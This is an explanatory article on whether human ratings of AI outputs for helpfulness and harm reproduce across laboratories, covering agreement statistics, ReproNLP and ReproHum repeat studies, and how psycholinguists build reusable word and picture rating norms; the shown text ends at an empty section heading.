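# Reproducible human ratings of AI outputs: scales, norms and rater populations

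## What does it mean for a rating of helpfulness or harm to be reproducible?

People who build and study AI systems regularly ask raters to read outputs, such as a chatbot's replies to questions, and score each one for a quality like helpfulness or harm. Developers use these ratings to compare models, build filters for unsafe text, and train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict what raters prefer and its predictions steer the chatbot's training. A rating is reproducible to the extent that a different team, usually with different raters, gets a similar result when it repeats the study. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long needed reproducible ratings of words and pictures. They publish norms, which are summaries of many people's ratings of each item on a fixed scale, for other laboratories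 to reuse.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to come off an antidepressant without seeing a doctor. The chatbot describes reducing the dose gradually and adds that a doctor should know about it. Two laboratories ask people to rate the reply for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The average rating is 2.1 in the first laboratory and 3.4 in the second. A developer who blocks replies rated above 3 would allow this one if they used the first laboratory's average, but block it if they used the second's.

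At least four things could have produced the gap, and they need different remedies. The simplest is that the laboratories used too few raters. If individual ratings of this reply have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and each laboratory used seven raters, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. With a hundred raters in each laboratory, it would almost never occur by chance.

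The laboratories may also recruit from different groups of people (rater pools). One may have hired nurses and the other US crowd workers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings, people with more exposure to online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. However, a model built on such traits explained only about 7% of the variance.

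Raters may also read the scale differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI replies on 5-point scales. The psychiatrists had a written rubric and had attended a 90-minute session to align their standards. On the boundaries scale, which rated how clearly a reply acknowledges the limits of an AI, one psychiatrist averaged 3.82 and another 2.13, a wider gap than between the two imaginary laboratories. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist reported giving high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one said they accepted any reply that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

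Finally, the instructions may differ. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) gave six pairs of researchers the same short definitions and the same chatbot replies, and let each pair write its own guidelines for a five-point scale. For "information content", one pair scored replies on specificity, while another scored them on length and factual accuracy. Two pairs gave at least a 3 to relevant replies that contained nothing new, while two others scored such replies low.

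### The rating task and its missing answer key

A rating task consists of an item (here a single reply), a question about it, a rating scale with labels, instructions, and a rule, usually the mean, for combining many answers into one score. It may also include anchors, which are labels or example items that tell raters what a given point on the scale stands for. None of these parts supplies a correct answer. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts asking how good a generated story is with asking whether 99 is the largest two-digit number. Most questions about helpfulness and harm are like the question about the story.

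Harm has no answer key because it depends on who reads the reply and what that person does next, and the rater sees neither. Helpfulness has a different problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The antidepressant reply could do well on one of these and badly on another.

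Developers differ in how far they define helpfulness and harm for raters. OpenAI's labelling instructions, published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), define "helpful" as following the user's intention and helping to solve the task. They rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. The exception is an output that is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as therapy or medical advice. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about both words. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the resulting data, found that most workers who wrote prompts to provoke harmful replies took harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. But some prompts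 could hardly provoke a harmful reply, such as a question about whether time flows only forward.

Researchers can reasonably give raters open instructions, to learn how the raters themselves understand a word such as "helpful", or written rules, to apply the laboratory's definition. But a rating made under one set of instructions is not a repeat of a rating made under the other. Since nobody can mark raters right or wrong, researchers can only compare ratings with other ratings.

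### Repeatability, reproducibility, reliability and validity

Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, takes two of these terms from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when they are repeated within a short time with the same procedure, people, instrument and place. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when some of those conditions change, and whoever reports it should list which ones. Belz gives the example of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, whose weight ranges from 87.2 to 92 grams across seven weighings. One person weighed it twice on the same pocket scales in 2021 and got 87.47 and 87.37 grams. The same person got 88.1 grams both times on a bench scale. The heaviest readings seem to date from before a conservation treatment that removed dirt and corrosion, so part of the spread comes from a change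 in the ring.

The neck ring also shows why Belz wants repeatability measured first. A difference of 0.7 grams between two scales is meaningful only because each scale varies by 0.1 grams or less. The equivalent for ratings is to ask the same person to rate the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting from the chatbot, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case, which they found while looking for conflicts, but Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item within a short interval. They also note that ratings in the middle of a rating scale are the least stable.

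From here on, reliability means how far a single study's scores reflect differences between the items rather than noise or who happened to rate them. (Some authors use the word just for agreement between raters.) Validity is whether the scores capture the quality the laboratory meant to measure.

Ratings can be perfectly reproducible and still invalid. Two laboratories might ask lay people to score the truthfulness of AI-written medical answers from 1 to 5, with no time to check facts. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to read and process, and current models write very fluently. Both laboratories would probably report similarly high averages because they had measured fluency instead of truthfulness, and a third laboratory with a thousand raters would repeat the error. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals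 and found that 9 used perception-based scales of this sort to judge factual correctness and completeness.

Lee and colleagues point to a related case from SummEval, an earlier study of machine-written summaries. Its crowd workers agreed reasonably well with one another and its experts agreed well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings did not correlate, so the groups can hardly have measured the same quality.

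### What goes into a single rating

A simple model makes it easier to see where the two laboratories could have parted ways:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + (rater-by-item interaction and noise)

Suppose the mean rating across all replies and raters in the pool is 2.5. The antidepressant reply is somewhat more harmful than average, so its item effect is +0.4. One rater is severe and scores everything high, so her rater effect is +0.8. These add up to a predicted rating of 3.7, but she gives the reply a 4, and the remaining +0.3 belongs to the last term. She may have gone through withdrawal herself and judge this topic more harshly than other topics, which would be a rater-by-item interaction, or she may have misread a sentence, which would be noise. One rating per rater and item is not enough to separate the two, so generalizability theory, the branch of test statistics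 that splits scores up in this way, combines them. Having her rate the same reply again later can separate them, because the interaction persists while the noise changes.

A norm is an estimate of the overall mean plus the item effect, which is 2.9 in this example. That is the average score the reply would get if everyone in the rater pool rated it on this scale under these instructions. The rater effects and the last term average to zero over the pool by definition, so for a norm they are only a source of error.

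Each possible cause affects a different part of the sum. With few raters, the rater effects and residuals do not average out. With different rater pools, they average out around different centres, so adding raters only makes the gap more certain. A rater who reads every point on the scale as milder than others do has a rater effect. One who avoids 1 and 5 scores the harmless items too high and the harmful ones too low, which the additive model can capture only in the interaction. Different instructions can change the item effect itself. If one laboratory asks how bad the worst outcome could be and the other asks how likely any harm is, they are estimating different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the same number.

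We need ratings of more than one reply to tell whether two laboratories' scores differ by a constant or their raters order the replies differently. If the second laboratory scores about 1.3 points higher on each of two hundred replies, subtracting a constant would bring the scores together. That correction would not work if it scored medical replies higher and insults lower than the first laboratory, because its raters would be ordering the replies differently.

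### Agreement beyond chance

The commonest way to report how well raters agree is an agreement coefficient, which has the general form

1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

where the expected disagreement is what raters would produce by handing out their usual mix of answers at random. Jacob Cohen introduced the best-known version, kappa, in 1960, for two raters who sort the same items into categories. Suppose that two raters label 20 replies as harmful or harmless:

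| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 1 | 2 |
| First rater: harmless | 2 | 15 |

The two raters disagree on 4 of the 20 replies, a rate of 0.20. Each calls 3 replies harmful, or 15%. Two people labeling replies at random at that rate would disagree with probability 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.255, or about 0.22, even though the raters agreed on 80% of the replies.

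If half of the replies are harmful instead, so that the counts are 8, 2, 2 and 8, the raters still agree on 80% of them, but the expected disagreement rises to 0.5 and kappa to 0.60. Kappa therefore depends on how common harm is in the sample as well as on the raters. Elangovan and colleagues doubt that correcting for chance always makes sense for conscientious raters, who are not guessing, and they advise looking at percentage agreement as well.

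Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but can be used more widely. *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains that it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count ratings of 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can also be negative, as in the −0.203 that Jafari and colleagues report for the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries.

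They take that figure as a sign of structured conflict between the experts, but under the additive model, a difference in severity could explain it more simply. If one rater always answers 4 and another always answers 2, they never put two replies in opposite order. Alpha is still negative, because random pairs drawn from their pooled answers would match about half the time and the real pairs never do. The boundaries scores show a similar pattern. The lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 in 170 cases, and the strict one gave a 2 in 163 of them. Alpha drops both when raters differ in severity and when they order items differently, so we can't tell from alpha alone which has happened. The interviews are better evidence of a conflict of principle.

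High agreement within one laboratory also doesn't guarantee agreement with another. Two of the pairs in the study by Lee and colleagues discussed their disagreements until their average kappa reached 0.7, then gave their guidelines to crowd workers. When the workers rated how humanlike replies were, kappa was 0.19 among those using one pair's guidelines, 0.30 among those using the other's, and 0.09 between workers using different guidelines.

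### Split-half reliability

Agreement coefficients describe single raters, but a norm is an average of many ratings, which can be much more stable than the individual ratings. To measure split-half reliability, researchers randomly divide each item's ratings into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of item averages. They repeat this with many random splits and take the mean correlation. *Ruddit* (2021), a set of offensiveness norms for Reddit comments, used 100 splits and adapted the method to comparisons between comments. A high correlation means that repeating the study with similar raters should give the items similar scores.

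This number can be high even when single raters agree poorly. Suppose real differences between items make up a quarter of the variance in single ratings, and interaction and noise make up the rest. Two single raters then correlate at only 0.25. If each half averages 20 raters, the item variance stays at 0.25 while the rest shrinks to 0.75/20, or 0.0375, so the two halves correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0375), or 0.87. Adding raters makes the average more stable but doesn't increase agreement between individuals, a distinction that *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion ratings in 28 languages, draws explicitly. The effect is modest among the psychiatrists, whose pooled reliability Jafari and colleagues put at 0.269 for one rater and 0.525 for the average of three.

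Reliability also depends on how much the rated items differ, since their variance is in the formula. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a reliability of only 0.60 for scores on one safety dimension, and attributes it to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum.

A high split-half reliability within each laboratory does not show that the two laboratories' ratings agree. Both halves of a study come from the same rater pool and work under the same instructions, so any effects peculiar to that pool or those instructions appear in both. A correlation also ignores any constant difference in level. Each laboratory could report a split-half reliability of 0.9 for its full set of replies even though the antidepressant reply was rated 2.1 in one and 3.4 in the other.

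## How well do human ratings of AI outputs reproduce today?

Before a laboratory can repeat a rating study, it needs to know what the original team did. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked how much of this published papers contain. Using keyword searches and language models, they narrowed 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 down to 1,891 that study longer generated texts, such as summaries or chatbot replies, and have people evaluate them. They then coded 284 of the papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand on 20 criteria, including these:

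| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any demographic detail about raters | 71% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| An agreement figure | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Rules for including or excluding raters | 14% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
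| A calculation of how many items the study needed | 0% |

The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria. Mei and colleagues expect most studies to meet 15 or 16, since not every criterion applies to every design. Only five papers met more than 13. The coders gave credit for any information at all, so a paper that printed one line of instructions counted as reporting its guidelines.

The percentages are approximate because the coders did not always agree on what a paper reported. On a trial set of five papers, their answers to yes-or-no questions matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, though a later passage of the same paper gives 73% and 0.54. Still, coding errors could not plausibly be large enough to raise the 10% figure above half.

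These gaps matter even to a reader who never repeats the study. The most common number of raters was three, and the median study had 170 items. If one system averages 3.4 and another 3.2, and the paper gives no standard error, a reader can't know whether three other raters would have reversed the order. The raw ratings would help, but Pandita and Welty (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that studies typically collect three to five ratings per item and don't keep persistent identifiers for raters. Without identifiers, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from a severe rater or from someone who objected to that particular reply.

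### Results from repeated studies

The largest recent set of repeats comes from ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in which laboratories rerun published human evaluations. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) present eight repeats of six experiments and say they expect this edition to be the last. In each experiment, people judged the outputs of several text-generating systems on one quality.

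They compare the scores using a coefficient of variation, which is the spread of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their average, corrected for the small number of studies. Zero means identical scores. They call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They also count how many pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

| Quality judged | Raters (original / repeats) | Possible answers | Coefficient | Pairs in the same order |
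|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 / 7 | best and worst of four | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases | unknown / 120 / 120 | closer of two | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 / 5 | 1 to 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning kept after a change of style | 6 / 6 | 0 to 100 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 / 4 / 4 | better of two | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
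| Factual errors in definitions | 2 / 2 | yes or no | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

In three of the six experiments, every pair of systems kept the same order when the experiment was repeated. In the two experiments whose scores reproduced most closely, raters compared outputs instead of scoring them one by one. The experiment on overall quality also used comparisons, but its two repeats differed on which system was better.

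In the readability experiment, the three systems' average scores fell from 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 in the original study to 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14 in the repeat, but their order stayed the same. A developer picking the best system would have made the same choice both times. One who required an average of at least 4 would have accepted all three systems in the original study but only one in the repeat.

In the experiment on changes of style, the order changed as well. One system had the highest average in the original study, at about 90 out of 100, and the lowest in the repeat, at 46. (The original paper had shown its results only as a bar chart, so the team that repeated it had to estimate the scores by counting pixels.)

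Belz and colleagues also bring together all 26 experiments from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. By their cut-offs, 8 have good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor. The cut-offs are based on what human evaluations have achieved so far, so "good" means good relative to other human evaluations. Whether a coefficient of 10 is low enough depends on how close the systems' scores are.

Experiments with more raters tended to reproduce better. All but one of those with seven or more raters had a coefficient under 23. Experiments that offered few possible answers also reproduced well. The two with the worst coefficients both asked raters to count something in the text. These patterns are hard to interpret causally, because easy tasks often have few possible answers and are cheap to run with many raters.

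The coefficient can also exaggerate a difference when scores are low. In one original study, raters counted how many facts in a text the data supported and how many it contradicted. The coefficient was 12 for supported facts and 85 for contradicted ones, with the same number of raters. Contradicted facts are presumably much rarer, and a change in their average from 0.5 to 1 is large as a percentage but is only half a fact per text.

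### The studies that nobody could repeat

The ReproNLP results come from experiments that another team was able to rerun, which makes them unusual. Most of the repeats belong to ReproHum, a project with more than twenty partner laboratories. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, describe how the project looked for suitable experiments:

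| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers from two leading venues, 2018 to 2022, that mention "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| After removing papers with no new human evaluation, and a few that were too expensive or needed specialists such as doctors | 116 |
| With enough public information to rerun an experiment | about 5% of the 116 |
| With enough information after up to three emails to the authors | 20 |

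The 20 papers contained 28 experiments, 8 of which still had at least one unclear detail. To check the 5% estimate, the team drew another 20 papers at random and again found enough public information for only 5% of them. The dataset and language were clear for all 26 experiments in those papers, but the number of raters was clear for only 14, and whether raters had received instructions or worked examples was clear for only 3.

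Even when they had the details of an experiment, Belz and colleagues found problems while preparing to repeat it, including reporting mistakes, script errors, and researchers who had intervened by hand while the experiment was running. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024) report in *ReproHum #0927-03* that the project's first phase reran six evaluations and found major flaws in all six. The organisers then chose 16 experiments for a second round and assigned each to two laboratories working independently.

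The repeat studies available by 2022 had reproduced the original results poorly. Belz and colleagues found that no study ranking several systems kept the same full ranking on every criterion when it was repeated. The 2025 results look better, but this could easily be because the experiments were different. Reporting doesn't seem to have improved much recently, since Mei and colleagues found similar reporting rates from 2023 to 2025.

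### One set of definitions, four pairs of raters

ReproHum repeated an experiment from *Generating Scientific Definitions with Controllable Complexity*, a 2022 paper by Tal August and colleagues. The experiment compared three systems that write definitions of scientific terms for either general or specialist readers. The SVM reranker generates 100 candidate definitions and uses a classifier to choose one, while GeDi and DExperts steer the wording during generation. Each system wrote one simple and one technical definition for each of 50 terms, for a total of 300 definitions. Two raters scored the fluency of every definition from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), with no labels on the points between.

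Laboratories in Groningen and Tilburg each repeated this with two newly recruited raters. The Tilburg team also rated definitions themselves, and two team members completed all 300, which gives a fourth set of scores. *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports the Groningen results, and *ReproHum* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2024) reports the Tilburg results.

| Average fluency | Original | Groningen | Tilburg, recruited raters | Tilburg, two team members |
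|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 3.62 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.28 | 2.27 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.52 | not reported |

All four pairs of raters put the systems in the same order. Both teams also confirmed the original paper's claim that the SVM reranker was significantly more fluent than each of the other systems. The original paper also described its definitions as close to "very" fluent, but Li and colleagues got an average of 3.02 and could not confirm that.

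Groningen's recruited pair gave lower scores than in the original, by a fairly constant amount. If we subtract 0.7 from each of the three original averages, they all come within 0.2 of Groningen's, as we would expect if these raters were simply more severe. Tilburg's recruited pair scored two systems about 0.6 lower than in the original but DExperts almost the same, so no single constant accounts for the difference. In their scores, the gap between the best and worst systems is 0.84 points, down from 1.38 in the original.

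The two Tilburg pairs provide the most informative comparison because they rated the same definitions through the same interface, with the same instructions. Their ratings differed by 0.5 points on the SVM reranker and by 0.66 on GeDi.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap. One of the recruited Tilburg raters had the lowest average correlation with the other raters, at 0.47. But this rater accidentally scored three lists of definitions twice, and the two sets of scores matched well, with a consistency score of 0.85. Van Miltenburg and colleagues conclude that people use the fluency scale differently but consistently.

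Some of these differences arose because raters had different ideas of what fluency includes. The original study had given examples of fluent and disfluent text but no definition, and the examples were no longer available, so the repeats used new ones. One system had defined the word "etchplain" as "See etchplain." One Tilburg rater marked this down as cheating, while others accepted it because the sentence itself was fluent. A Groningen rater treated factual accuracy as part of fluency. Raters in the original study were less likely to do this because they answered a separate question about accuracy.

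The original raters may also have had more in common. The paper describes them as trained, without saying how, and one of them was an author. In the review by Mei and colleagues, 13% of the papers that described their raters had used their own authors. Authors have probably discussed the quality they are measuring at length, which could raise agreement beyond what newly recruited raters can reach. It could also raise the scores, though two people are too few to show that it did.

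Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that whether they reproduced the study depends on what counts as success. The same system won, which they think matters most when comparing systems, but neither the averages nor the size of the difference between systems matched the original. I would add that checking only which system wins doesn't help a developer who uses a fixed threshold or a laboratory that wants to publish norms, since both depend on the averages.

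The coefficient of variation, used to measure reproducibility, depends on where the rating scale starts. Groningen's average for the SVM reranker was 3.02 and Tilburg's was 3.12, about equally far from the original 3.71, but Groningen reported a coefficient of 29% and Tilburg 17%. The difference arises mainly because Groningen shifted the scale to run from 0 to 3 before calculating the coefficient, which lowers the average and so raises the percentage.

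### Factual errors and small samples

Ratings of factual accuracy reproduced worse than ratings of fluency for the same 300 definitions, even though questions of accuracy usually have a correct answer. In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) asked two doctoral students in psychology, who were allowed to search the internet, to decide whether each definition contained an error. In the original study, both raters had found an error in 16% of the SVM reranker's definitions, 33% of GeDi's and 67% of DExperts'. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the SVM reranker's large advantage disappeared.

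The raters also scored how serious each error was, from 1 to 4. Alpha for these scores fell from 0.55 in the original study to 0.13. Raters said they had trouble with incomplete definitions and slight inaccuracies, and asked for clearer examples of each level. If a definition of a disease is true but leaves out its main symptom, raters cannot decide whether that is an error just by looking up the facts.

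Subject experts agreed more than non-experts about whether a definition contained an error. Two medical students rating the 174 medical definitions reached an alpha of 0.68, and two physics experts rating 42 physics definitions reached 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the psychology students on the full set. Both expert pairs agreed less about how serious the errors were, with alphas of 0.51 and 0.37. Experts may know the facts equally well and still disagree about how much a mistake matters. This is a concern for ratings of harm, which are often entirely about seriousness.

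Some original results may have rested on too few ratings. Dinkar and colleagues repeated a different fluency study, in which three people read each pair of text continuations and chose the more fluent one or called them equal. Their raters chose "equal" less often than the original raters. Agreement was low, with alpha averaging 0.13 and ranging from −0.08 to 0.35 across batches of 30 pairs.

They then took the two batches with the highest agreement and the two with the lowest, and increased the number of raters per batch from 3 to 20. The alphas then ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, which means that much of the apparent difference between batches had been chance. One of the four comparisons between systems also reversed. About a month later, they invited the 12 original raters of these batches back. Seven returned, and the alpha between their new and earlier answers was only 0.46.

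### What the Human Evaluation Datasheet records

ReproHum asks its teams to fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a template that Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz introduced in 2022 for recording the design of a rating experiment. It covers the number of items and raters, details about the raters, the possible answers, and whether raters score outputs directly, compare them or count something in them. Researchers also state whether the quality that raters judge concerns correctness, general goodness or some other feature, and whether it applies to the form of a text, its content or both. They then record whether raters judge an output by itself, against the input, or against something external such as known facts.

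Suppose the two laboratories that rated the antidepressant reply for harm had both completed a datasheet. If one had asked raters to check the advice against medical sources and the other had asked them only to read the reply, the laboratories' answers to the datasheet's last question would differ. Anyone comparing their ratings of 2.1 and 3.4 could then see that they had measured different things.

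But complete datasheets would not make the scores agree. The datasheets for Tilburg's two pairs of raters would be almost identical apart from the description of the raters, yet the pairs' scores differed by half a point or more on two of the three systems. A datasheet can record the question and the scale's labels, but it can't record that one rater penalises circular definitions and another doesn't unless the researchers discover this and write a rule for it.

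It is also hard to know which details are worth controlling. In its first batch of repeats, ReproHum tried to resolve every unclear detail of the original experiments. Belz and colleagues say the project stopped doing this because it was infeasible and because a good evaluation should be robust to minor differences. But minor differences can still have some effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters confirmed that the task was the same. Its own study with ten raters found a similar drop.

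None of the 26 ReproNLP experiments measured helpfulness or harm. The closest was a yes-or-no question about social acceptability, which had a coefficient of 10.5. So there is little direct evidence on how well the ratings that developers rely on would reproduce. Some would probably be harder to repeat than others, judging by how the developers defined them. Another laboratory could reuse OpenAI's written definition of "helpful", but where Anthropic relied on its crowd workers' own intuitions, repeating the study with different workers would also change the definition.

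## How do psycholinguists build rating norms that other laboratories can reuse?

Psycholinguists also work with ratings that depend on raters' own intuitions, such as ratings of how pleasant the word "kitten" is. A laboratory that needs pleasant words can usually pick them from published norms instead of collecting its own ratings.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether people remember concrete words better than abstract ones. In English norms from 1982, "table" scores 6.8 out of 7 for concreteness and "heaven" scores 2.5 (Bonin et al., 2018). The researcher can pick fifty words that score about as high as "table" and fifty that score about as low as "heaven". She can also use norms to check that the two groups are equally pleasant and familiar, so that neither quality explains a difference in memory. A second laboratory can repeat the experiment with new words that have the same scores.

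Some researchers also use norms to estimate the mood of a text by combining the ratings of all its words. Others train programs on norms to estimate scores for words that nobody has rated.

### From 1,034 words to 37,058

Early norms came from students filling in paper booklets. Bellezza et al. (1986) had 26 to 33 psychology students rate the words in each of five booklets for pleasantness. They used a 5-point scale because their computer facilities could score the answer sheets automatically.

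In 1999, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang at the University of Florida published the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which became the standard list for research on emotion. About 50 people rated each of its 1,034 words on three 9-point scales: how pleasant the word made them feel (valence), how excited (arousal), and how much in control (dominance). Raters answered by choosing from a row of simple drawings of a human figure.

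A list of this length is enough for an experiment with a few dozen words, but some studies now analyse how people recognise tens of thousands. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) covers more than thirteen times as many words on the same three scales, using raters recruited online. *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014) covers more words still, but only for concreteness. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) covers fewer words but has ratings on nine scales, including how easily people can picture what the word refers to and how big it is.

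| Norms | Items | Scales | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEW, 1999 | 1,034 words | 3, from 1 to 9 | about 50 |
| Warriner and colleagues, 2013 | 13,915 words | 3, from 1 to 9 | 18 to 30 for most |
| Concreteness norms, 2014 | 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions | 1, from 1 to 5 | at least 25 for most |
| Glasgow Norms, 2018 | 5,553 words | 9, from 1 to 9 or 1 to 7 | about 33 |

*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* contain ratings of 39,707 concepts on 11 dimensions, such as how strongly people experience each concept through touch or hearing. In *Iconicity ratings for 14,000+ English words*, Winter, Lupyan and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,400 Americans how much words such as "crash" resemble what they mean.

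The Florida group also built norms for pictures in the International Affective Picture System, which by 2005 contained 956 colour photographs, from household furniture to mutilated bodies. Two people can attend to different parts of the same photograph, so the group controlled the viewing time as well as the questions. About 100 college students, half of them women, rated the pictures in sets of 60. They saw each picture for 6 seconds and had 15 seconds to rate its valence, arousal and dominance. The group also collected separate norms from children aged 7 to 14, who got simpler instructions and 20 seconds per picture. Other researchers have collected new ratings of the same pictures in countries such as Hungary, Brazil, India and Chile instead of assuming that the American averages apply there.

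### How Warriner and colleagues collected their ratings

Warriner and colleagues began with 1,029 of the 1,034 ANEW words, having lost the other five to a programming error. They added words that people in an earlier study had named as examples of categories such as diseases and occupations. For the rest, they took a list of 30,000 words found in subtitles and chose the most frequent ones that at least 70% of earlier raters had known, since people can't usefully rate a word they don't know. They used only dictionary forms, such as "sing" rather than "sang".

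They divided the words into 43 lists of about 350. Each list opened with ten calibrator words that covered the whole scale. For valence, these ran from "jail" (average 1.91 in ANEW) through "industry" (5.07) to "free" (8.25). Raters scored the calibrators like any other word, so they learned what range to expect without being told which number to give. Each list also mixed 40 control words from ANEW with the new words, so the team could compare their own averages with the published ones.

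The team closely followed ANEW's instructions, asking raters to report how they felt while reading each word, to go by their first reaction, and to choose 5 if they felt completely neutral. Several adjectives described each end of the scale, such as "pleased" and "satisfied" at one end and "annoyed" and "melancholic" at the other. The team replaced ANEW's drawings with numbered buttons and had each rater score a list on one dimension, whereas ANEW's raters had scored every word on all three.

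The valence scale ran from 1 for happy to 9 for unhappy, the same direction as ANEW's drawings. This probably confused some raters. About 9% of the data came from raters whose scores correlated negatively with the averages, and some of them had apparently reported that "jail" made them very happy. The team assumed that these raters had read the scale backwards, so it reversed their scores. In the published norms, high numbers mean happy, excited or in control.

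The raters were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned 75 cents per list, which took about 14 minutes, or 2.4 seconds per word. The team first collected 20 sets of ratings per list, then reposted lists until nearly every word had at least 18 usable ratings. The final data came from 1,827 people aged 16 to 87, about 60% of them women.

The team removed raters who gave every word the same score or rated fewer than 100 words. They also removed any remaining list whose scores correlated with the averages at less than 0.10. They kept 95% of the ratings for valence, 89% for arousal and 74% for dominance.

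These rules catch people who click at random, but they can also remove or reverse the scores of someone who reacts differently from most. This is probably rare for valence, since few people would find a word like "jail" pleasant. But carelessness seems less likely to explain all the missing dominance ratings, which make up a quarter of the total. The final raters are likely to agree more than the original participants did.

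The team published the average, standard deviation and number of ratings for each word on each dimension. An average near the middle of the scale can come from raters who all feel neutral or from raters who disagree, and the standard deviation helps distinguish the two. The file also gives separate figures for men and women, younger and older raters, and raters with more and less education.

### Reliability by dimension and by group

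Valence ratings were much more reliable than the other two:

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a word's ratings | 1.68 | 2.30 | 2.16 |
| Split-half reliability | 0.914 | 0.689 | 0.770 |
| Correlation with ANEW | 0.953 | 0.759 | 0.795 |
| Correlation between men and women | 0.789 | 0.516 | 0.593 |
| Correlation between older and younger raters | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.591 |
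| Correlation between more and less educated raters | 0.831 | 0.467 | 0.608 |

The ratings correlate better with ANEW, which comes from a different laboratory, than the two halves of the raters correlate with each other. This is probably because ANEW averages ratings from about 50 people per word, while each half has only about 11.

Small samples also affect comparisons between groups. On arousal, American men's and women's ratings correlate at 0.516, which is lower than the 0.692 between these norms and a Spanish version of ANEW. But the men's average for a word comes from only eight or nine ratings. If the split-half figure of 0.689 applies to the full average of about 24 raters, samples of this size would correlate at only about 0.50 even if men and women felt the same about every word. A similar calculation for valence gives 0.83, slightly above the observed 0.789, so men and women may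 differ slightly in how they rate valence.

The groups' overall averages were also close. Men averaged 5.13 for valence and 4.38 for arousal, while women averaged 5.00 and 4.10. Younger raters scored slightly higher than older ones on all three scales. The averages for more and less educated raters differed by at most 0.14 points, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which group scored higher.

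Warriner and colleagues found that men's and women's ratings differed significantly, at the 1% level, on fewer than 100 words per dimension, and they describe group differences as quite limited. However, about 140 of the 13,915 words would pass a 1% threshold by chance, so this count is weak evidence either way. The kinds of words that differed are more informative. Men gave higher ratings to weapons, taboo words and sexual terms, and the team advises researchers who study those subjects to check the separate figures for men and women. The same advice could matter for ratings of AI outputs, because developers often want replies about sex and violence rated for harm.

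### Repeating the ratings elsewhere

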